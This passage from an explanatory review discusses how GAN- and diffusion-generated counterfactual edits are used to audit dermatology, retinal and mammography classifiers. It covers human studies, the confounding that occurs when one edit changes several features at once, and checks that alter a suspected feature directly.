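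The team then tested one of these readings without a generator. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a standard formula and ran the results through the classifiers. A pinker tint moved the output of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards "benign" and that of another, Scanoma, towards "malignant", as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest average change in output was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is better evidence than a rating of how meaningful an edit looks, because the results could have contradicted the reading. But the team had no reliable way to add or remove most of the other features separately, so the experiment confirms the reading for only one feature.

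In the doctoral thesis *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) adds that the two dermatologists usually agreed on which features had an effect and in which direction, but not on how often the features appeared, so the frequencies are only a rough guide to a feature's importance. DeGrave also warns that the GANs may rarely change the size of a spot, because GANs are poor at making large changes in shape. If a classifier relied on size, the edits might not show it.

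### Edits made by diffusion models

Researchers have since largely moved to diffusion models. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first method to edit images by steering the denoising steps with a classifier's gradient, and later methods have tried to make the changes more meaningful or to use text. The edits look more realistic than before, and recent human studies have mostly measured that realism.

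Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, edited retinal photographs to add or remove signs of diabetic eye disease. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the edited image out of three. They were right 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing, whereas ophthalmologists spotted edits from an older method 90% of the time. In a second test, five ophthalmologists looked for disease in 20 real and 20 edited photographs. They judged 81% of the real ones and 78% of the edited ones correctly, but the team had chosen edits that most people in the first test had mistaken for real photographs.

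These results show that the edits contain convincing signs of disease, but a diffusion model trained on diseased retinas could produce such signs whatever the classifier relied on. Edits guided by the ordinary classifier alone were often barely visible, so Ilanchezian and colleagues combined its gradient with that of a second, less accurate classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. Some of what a viewer sees may therefore reflect what the second classifier learned rather than what the ordinary one did.

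*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) also reports a study in which radiologists gave middling realism scores to many edited mammograms and to many real ones. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) makes smaller edits using only the classifier, and leaves for future work whether these edits help clinicians audit the classifier.

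*Explaining in Diffusion* (2025) describes two user studies. One examined the quality of its edits and how well they separate attributes, and the other compared its method with StylEx and heatmaps. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) instead use edits to teach people to tell similar categories apart, such as monarch and viceroy butterflies. Someone could learn that difference well and still not know which part of it a particular classifier uses. No one seems to have repeated Sixt's test, which used known biases and a grid of examples, on edits from a diffusion model.

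### When one edit changes several things

The main weakness of generated edits is that a single edit can change several related features. A generator learns from photographs where some features tend to occur together, so a single coordinate may control more than one of them. Ilanchezian and colleagues note that the codes of GANs trained on retinal images mix properties of the patient with the type of camera and the lighting.

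Suppose an edit changes two features by small amounts $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$. The classifier's score $s$ then changes by about

$$\Delta s \approx \frac{\partial s}{\partial a}\,\Delta a + \frac{\partial s}{\partial b}\,\Delta b$$

A viewer sees $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ but not how much each contributes to the change in the classifier's score. For example, an edit might add glasses to a face and also deepen its wrinkles slightly. Suppose the score for "old" rises by 10 points, 2 because of the glasses and 8 because of the wrinkles. Everyone may still write "glasses". The StylEx user studies could not have revealed this mistake. In Sixt's study, the background made no consistent contribution to the score, but some people saw it change and assumed that it mattered.

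Researchers can reduce the problem by changing how they train the generator. In the GAN method that DeGrave's team started from, the discriminator compared each edited image with real images that the classifier gave the same output. That rewarded the generator for adding anything typical of those images, even features that the classifier ignored. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to compare edits with real images of every kind, so an edit only has to look real. This removes one reason for irrelevant changes, but features that often occur together in photographs may still change together.

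Limiting where an edit can make changes also helps. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) argue that existing diffusion methods are imprecise about which regions they change. *MaskDiME* restricts the edit to regions that matter for the decision. A mask can stop the background from changing along with an animal, but it can't separate the colour of a skin spot from its texture, because both occupy the same pixels.

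A network that estimates each property, like the one Sixt's team used, can measure unwanted changes directly. However, it needs training images in which the properties vary independently, and it detects changes only in the properties someone thought to include.

The most convincing check is to change the suspected feature by some other means, as DeGrave's team did with the pink tint. Sometimes this can be done in the real world. DeGrave describes an earlier study in which researchers photographed skin before and after marking it with a purple surgical marker, and found that the ink affected a skin-cancer classifier approved for use in Europe. Someone could similarly test the eyeliner interpretation by photographing the same eyes with and without make-up.

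Some features are harder to isolate. In many of the edits that dermatologists examined in DeGrave's study, the skin around the spot was darker in the "malignant" version. This could mean that the classifiers respond to skin tone, dim lighting, or both. The team tried to separate these by changing the brightness of the images, but the results depended on how they changed it. Either explanation would be a concern for patients with dark skin, since cameras are often designed to expose light skin correctly.
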